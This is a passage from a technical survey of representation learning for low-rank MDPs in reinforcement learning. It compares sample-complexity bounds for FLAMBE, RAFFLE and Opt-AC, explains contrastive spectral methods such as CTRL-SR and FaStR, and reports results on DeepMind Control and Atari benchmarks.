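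Agarwal, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and Sun introduced the low-rank setting in 2020 with an algorithm called FLAMBE. FLAMBE explores without a reward and learns a model that can later be used to plan for any reward. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares FLAMBE's guarantee with those of two successors, Rep-UCB and RAFFLE, and of the paper's own algorithm, Opt-AC. The last column of the table evaluates each formula for d = 10, H = 100, ten actions and ε = 1. The table omits a factor of log|Θ| from the four upper bounds.

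| Result | Episodes, leading term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE | H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |
| Rep-UCB | H⁷d⁴A²/ε² | 10²⁰ |
| RAFFLE | H⁵d⁴A²/ε² | 10¹⁶ |
| Opt-AC | H⁵d³A²/ε² | 10¹⁵ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | HdA/ε² | 10⁴ |

With known features, the formula for LSVI-UCB gives 10¹¹ episodes. In this example, the best guarantee therefore requires 10⁴ log|Θ| times as many episodes when the features must be learned. The upper and lower bounds are far enough apart that the true increase could be much smaller.

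### Replacing planning with regression

These are sample counts, and the earlier algorithms also needed a subroutine that finds the optimal policy of a learned model. To compare such subroutines, Huang and colleagues count the regressions that each one needs and how accurate those regressions must be. Evaluating a fixed policy to within ε on average takes one regression with a squared error of about ε²/H. The best known method of finding an optimal policy takes H regressions, each with a squared error of about

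ε² / (AC)^{2H},

where C ≥ 1 measures how well the sampled states cover the possible next states. With ten actions and 100 steps, that is 10⁻²⁰⁰ even if C = 1. A better method may exist, since these figures are upper bounds.

Opt-AC needs only policy evaluation. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Fit a model (φ̂, μ̂) to all past transitions by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the bonus 3H × min{α√(φ̂ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂), 1}, where Λ̂ is the Gram matrix of the learned features.
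3. Inside the model, work backwards from the last step. At each step, estimate the value of every action, given the policy already chosen for later steps, and pick the best action. Cap each estimate at the number of steps left.
4. In the real environment, follow the new policy for a while, take two random actions and record what happens. Repeat this for each possible starting point of the random actions.

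Step 3 is still a form of planning, because with exact evaluations it would find the optimal policy of the optimistic model. The error analysis improves because the errors now have to be small only on average over the states that the optimal policy would visit in the learned model, so they add up instead of multiplying. A smaller bonus, with a coefficient of order H√A instead of H√(d² + A), saves a factor of d over RAFFLE.

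The required accuracy is polynomial but can still be unattainable. The algorithm needs a sampling distribution that covers the optimal policy's states to within a factor C. Suppose a robot has six state variables and the optimal policy keeps each within a tenth of its range. Uniform sampling then has C = 10⁶. With ten actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, each regression must reach a squared error of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. The learned model generates the data for these regressions, so they require no additional real episodes.

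The analysis also counts fitting φ and μ in step 1 as a single call to a supervised-learning routine. It therefore reduces reinforcement learning to a nonconvex fitting problem without showing that any algorithm can solve it quickly. Huang and colleagues cite computational hardness results by Rohatgi and Foster for block MDPs, a special case of low-rank MDPs.

### Random features for smooth transitions

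The guarantee for Opt-AC requires exactly low-rank transitions. Huang and colleagues separately prove that many environments are approximately low-rank, extending the earlier result for Gaussian noise to other smooth distributions. If the next-state density p(s′) is smooth enough, it is a sum of waves:

p(s′) = ∫ c(w) e^{2πi w·s′} dw, with c(w) = E[ e^{−2πi w·s′} | s,a ].

The coefficient c(w) depends only on the state and action, and the wave depends only on the next state, so the formula is linear with infinitely many features. The construction picks d frequencies w at random, uses their cosines and sines as μ(s′), and estimates the coefficients for φ(s,a) by averaging over next states sampled from (s,a).

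The theorem assumes a bounded state space and a bounded density with more continuous derivatives than there are state variables. It also assumes that the density and its lower-order derivatives vanish at the boundary. Under these assumptions, about 1/ζ² features are enough to approximate the density of every next state to within ζ.

This error applies to each next state separately, and these errors add up over the state space. The hidden constants also depend on the noise. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in D variables, a rough calculation suggests that the number of random features needed to keep the total error fixed grows as 1/σ^{2D}. With six variables, halving σ would multiply that number by 4,096. The theorem does not cover deterministic transitions, which have no bounded density. Huang and colleagues leave a learning guarantee for approximately low-rank MDPs to future work.

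The experiments test a simpler algorithm on six Gym control tasks with four random seeds. A network learns φ by predicting the next state, and a two-layer network on top of φ estimates the values. The policy follows the update rule of SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard deep reinforcement learning method, instead of the backward procedure in the theorem. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average return was 4,994 for ordinary SAC, 6,152 with the learned features, and 6,454 with both the features and the bonus. On the four-legged Ant, the features raised the return from 2,081 to 2,701, but adding the bonus lowered it to 1,910. On Pendulum, ordinary SAC was slightly better than both variants.

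### A contrastive method, step by step

Maximum likelihood is impractical in large state spaces because the predicted probabilities must sum to 1 over all next states, for every state-action pair. Contrastive methods avoid computing this sum by training a network to distinguish real next states from false ones. One of them is Speder, which *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* describes and tests. It estimates the density ratio

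g(s,a,s′) = P(s′ | s,a) / p(s′),

where p(s′) is how often s′ occurs as a next state in the data as a whole. A ratio above 1 means that the action a in state s makes s′ more likely than usual. With the exploration bonus from the theory included, the method works as follows.

1. Store every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a buffer.
2. For each stored pair (s,a), take the real next state s′₊ and draw a false one, s′₋, at random from the buffer.
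3. Train two networks, φ(s,a) and ν(s′), to minimise

   L(φ,ν) = E[ (φ(s,a)·ν(s′₋))² ] − 2 E[ φ(s,a)·ν(s′₊) ].

A second loss trains φ to predict the reward. The algorithm then holds φ fixed and fits Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) by regression on r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the policy's action in s′. It adds an exploration bonus to the reward, computed as in LSVI-UCB but from the Gram matrix of the learned features. Finally, it adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values, collects more data and repeats the process.

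The loss in step 3 equals the squared error E[(g − φ·ν)²], up to a constant, when s′ is drawn independently of (s,a). Expanding the square gives

E[g²] − 2E[g × φ·ν] + E[(φ·ν)²].

The first term does not depend on the networks. In the second, averaging over false next states weighted by g is the same as averaging over real ones, so training does not require knowing g. If φ·ν matches the ratio exactly, then μ(s′) = p(s′)ν(s′) satisfies the linear MDP formula for transitions, and the values of every policy are linear in φ provided the reward is too.

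A small example shows what happens when d is too small. Suppose the data contain two state-action pairs, x and y, equally often. Pair x always leads to state A, and y leads to A or B with equal probability. Overall, A makes up 75% of next states and B makes up 25%. The four ratios are

g(x,A) = 4/3, g(x,B) = 0, g(y,A) = 2/3 and g(y,B) = 2.

Two features can fit all four, which gives a loss of −4/3. With one feature, the best possible loss is −1, which the network reaches by setting φ·ν = 1 everywhere. It then predicts the same next states for x and y. If only B leads to a reward, the feature omits the difference between x and y that affects reward.

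In general, the loss keeps the d largest components of a rescaled transition matrix, whether or not they are relevant to the reward. The features also depend on how often the buffer contains each pair.

Three other methods in the same study use different formulas for the transitions. LV-Rep assumes a hidden variable between the state-action pair and the next state. CTRL-SR and Diff-SR assume that

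P(s′ | s,a) is proportional to q(s′) exp(φ(s,a)·ν(s′)),

where q can be any fixed distribution. CTRL-SR trains the networks to pick out the real next state s′₀ from a list of candidates s′₀, s′₁, and so on:

L = −E[ log( exp(φ(s,a)·ν(s′₀)) / Σ_j exp(φ(s,a)·ν(s′_j)) ) ].

It first adds artificial noise of various strengths to all the candidates. The inner product now estimates the logarithm of a density ratio, up to a term that depends only on s and a. The transitions are therefore linear in infinitely many functions of φ, rather than in φ itself, by the same kernel identity as for Gaussian noise. Both methods approximate those functions with sines and cosines of φ, apply another nonlinear layer, and then take a weighted sum to get Q.

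### Results on simulated robots

*Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* tested all four methods on 27 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems ranging from a pendulum with three observed variables to a dog with 223. Each method used 512 features and was built on TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Training lasted a million frames, with five random seeds per task. TD3 and SAC solved most tasks but made little progress on hard ones such as making the dog trot. The four methods outperformed TD3 overall, most clearly on the dog and humanoid tasks.

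Speder, which fits Q as a linear function of φ, was generally the weakest of the four methods, and LV-Rep was the next weakest. The two methods with nonlinear layers on top of φ did best. Adding features helped both Speder and CTRL-SR, but CTRL-SR did better with the same number of features.

Another experiment also used errors in the value estimates to adjust φ. This improved results on every task tested, although it would be unnecessary if φ already made the transitions and rewards linear. The study's explanation is that a finite set of features probably leaves out directions that matter for values.

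On eight tasks with camera images, CTRL-SR and Diff-SR performed about as well as TD-MPC2 and Dreamer-V3 and took much less time to train. The latter two methods learn a model of the environment and use it to plan or to generate imagined experience.

Wu and Li (2026), in *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, reran CTRL-SR and Diff-SR and compared them with a new method, FaStR. It uses separate networks for states and actions and multiplies their outputs entry by entry:

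φ(s,a) = φ_S(s) ⊙ φ_A(a).

This lets the method reuse what it learns about a state across many actions. FaStR otherwise follows CTRL-SR, using the same contrastive loss, 512 features and a nonlinear value network. The table shows average final returns over eight seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Task | Action dimensions | SAC | TD-MPC2 | Diff-SR | CTRL-SR | FaStR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
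| Cheetah-Run | 6 | 885 | 933 | 910 | 898 | 899 |
| Walker-Run | 6 | 792 | 830 | 833 | 811 | 814 |
| Quadruped-Run | 12 | 884 | 919 | 903 | 910 | 941 |
| Humanoid-Stand | 21 | 428 | 673 | 761 | 752 | 858 |
| Humanoid-Walk | 21 | 229 | 589 | 440 | 394 | 591 |
| Humanoid-Run | 21 | 88 | 161 | 107 | 118 | 174 |
| Dog-Stand | 38 | 577 | 799 | 909 | 870 | 955 |
| Dog-Run | 38 | 67 | 181 | 310 | 505 | 538 |

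Learned transition features clearly helped on the dog tasks, where all three feature-learning methods beat SAC and TD-MPC2. On Humanoid-Walk, FaStR and TD-MPC2 were practically tied, and the other two feature-learning methods were well behind. No method came close to solving Humanoid-Run.

FaStR gave no improvement on seven other tasks with at most five action dimensions. On Hopper-Hop, where a one-legged robot repeatedly leaves the ground, it scored 246 points lower than CTRL-SR. On Acrobot-Swingup it scored 184, compared with 265 for CTRL-SR and 288 for SAC. Wu and Li suggest that an action's effect in these two tasks depends too strongly on the state for the product form to fit well.

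Some of the margins also depend on network size. On Humanoid-Stand, FaStR led CTRL-SR by 106 points with hidden layers of 512 units, but with 256 units the scores were 848 and 846. On Humanoid-Walk, FaStR had a large lead at all three widths tested.

Wu and Li also prove a better sample bound for FaStR than for a joint network if the product form is exact, but the bound is too weak to explain these results. For a humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 action variables, the guaranteed squared error in the transition density falls as n^{−1/67} for FaStR and n^{−1/88} for a joint network. Even with FaStR, halving the guaranteed error takes 2⁶⁷, or about 10²⁰, times as much data. Both bounds are upper bounds, so they do not prove that joint networks need more data.

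### Learning features for value iteration

Value iteration doesn't require linear transitions. *Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a way to learn features with low inherent Bellman error, meaning that the one-step backup of a linear function is also nearly linear.

One method draws many weight vectors θ from a normal distribution around the current weights and computes the backup TQ_θ of each function Q_θ = φ·θ. If the inherent Bellman error is zero, each θ has a weight vector θ̃(θ) such that TQ_θ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ̃(θ) for every state and action. A matrix of backups with one row per state-action pair and one column per θ then has rank at most d, the dimension of φ, so its leading singular vectors give suitable features.

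The obvious approach is to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of that equation. The Spectral Bellman Method instead alternates between two simpler losses. With the previous estimates φ_t and θ̃_t held fixed, it minimises

L₁(φ) = E[ φᵀΛ₂φ − 2 TQ_θ(s,a) φ·θ̃_t(θ) ],

L₂(θ̃) = E[ θ̃ᵀΛ₁θ̃ − 2 TQ_θ(s,a) φ_t·θ̃(θ) ],

where Λ₁ = E[φ_tφ_tᵀ] and Λ₂ = E[θ̃_tθ̃_tᵀ]. These updates imitate power iteration, a standard way to compute singular vectors, and an extra penalty discourages features that duplicate one another. To explore, the learner adds random noise to its weights before each episode, with more noise in directions that the data cover poorly. This is Thompson sampling.

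Nabati and colleagues added the method to two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and R2D2, and tested them on 55 Atari games for 100 million steps with ten random seeds. The table gives average scores, scaled so that random play is 0 and human performance is 1. The hard subset contains nine games that are difficult to explore or require long-term planning. Versions without Thompson sampling explore by occasionally choosing a random action.

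| Method | All games | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| DQN with Thompson sampling | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| DQN with spectral Bellman features | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| DQN with both | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| R2D2 | 3.21 | 0.40 |
| R2D2 with spectral Bellman features | 3.30 | 0.45 |
| R2D2 with both | 3.53 | 0.61 |

For DQN, combining the features with the exploration method improved the score by more than the sum of their separate gains, which supports the idea that the features contain useful information about uncertainty. With the same exploration, features trained with the plain squared loss scored 1.82 across all games, so the alternating losses also mattered. For R2D2, the features alone changed the score across all games by less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.2.

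The method did worse than DQN on Breakout and similar games, where one badly timed move ends a life. Nabati and colleagues attribute this to the exploration noise. They also found that the results depend heavily on how widely the method spreads its sampled weights.

### Whether the learned features are close to linear

The returns show that learning to predict transitions or backups can help an agent, but not that the resulting features satisfy the linear assumption. The control suite simulates its robots with deterministic physics, so no finite set of features can make their transitions linear, even approximately in total variation.

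The artificial noise in CTRL-SR and FaStR may partly explain why they work anyway. It smooths the transitions that the networks learn, and smooth transitions need far fewer features. CTRL-SR did much worse without noise, although *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to real and false next states becoming too easy to tell apart. Like the block model of the grid, a smoothed model can predict values well even when its next-state probabilities are wrong.

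The returns of CTRL-SR and FaStR are harder to interpret because their value networks have a hidden layer of 512 units on top of φ, and so can produce accurate values even if those values are far from linear in φ. The Spectral Bellman Method is a better test of linearity because, with DQN, it fits values as a weighted sum of its features. However, its loss considers only weights near the current ones and averages over states in the buffer. The inherent Bellman error is a worst case, so it could still be large for features with a small loss.

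In addition, most of these experiments use algorithms that the guarantees do not cover. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* proves a polynomial sample bound for an agent that uses the bonus and has the true features in its candidate set. The agents in its experiments do not use the bonus, and nobody has shown that their networks can represent the true features.

Wu and Li state what an exploring algorithm would need instead. For every value function V that LSVI-UCB might produce, some weight vector w must satisfy

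|r(s,a) + γE[V(s′) | s,a] − φ(s,a)·w| ≤ η for all s and a,

with η at most of order (1 − γ)ε. They point out that a small average error in the learned transitions does not imply this condition, because the error can be large in states that are rare in the data. Those are often the states that an exploring agent needs to visit.

The main evaluations in these studies measure returns or game scores. Wu and Li come closest to measuring linearity. They collected 500,000 transitions on each of 13 tasks and trained one predictor with the product form and another with a joint network for φ(s,a). The product form usually fitted slightly worse, and the gap was largest on Walker-Walk. This comparison shows how much separating states from actions worsens the fit, but not how far either predictor is from the true transitions.

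A more direct check would be to freeze φ, choose many functions of the next state, and compare how well a linear regression on φ and a flexible regression on the original state and action predict each one. Both regressions would use new data from several policies. Wu and Li's second measure uses targets of this kind (the next observation and random waves computed from it), but it too only compares the two learned predictors with each other.
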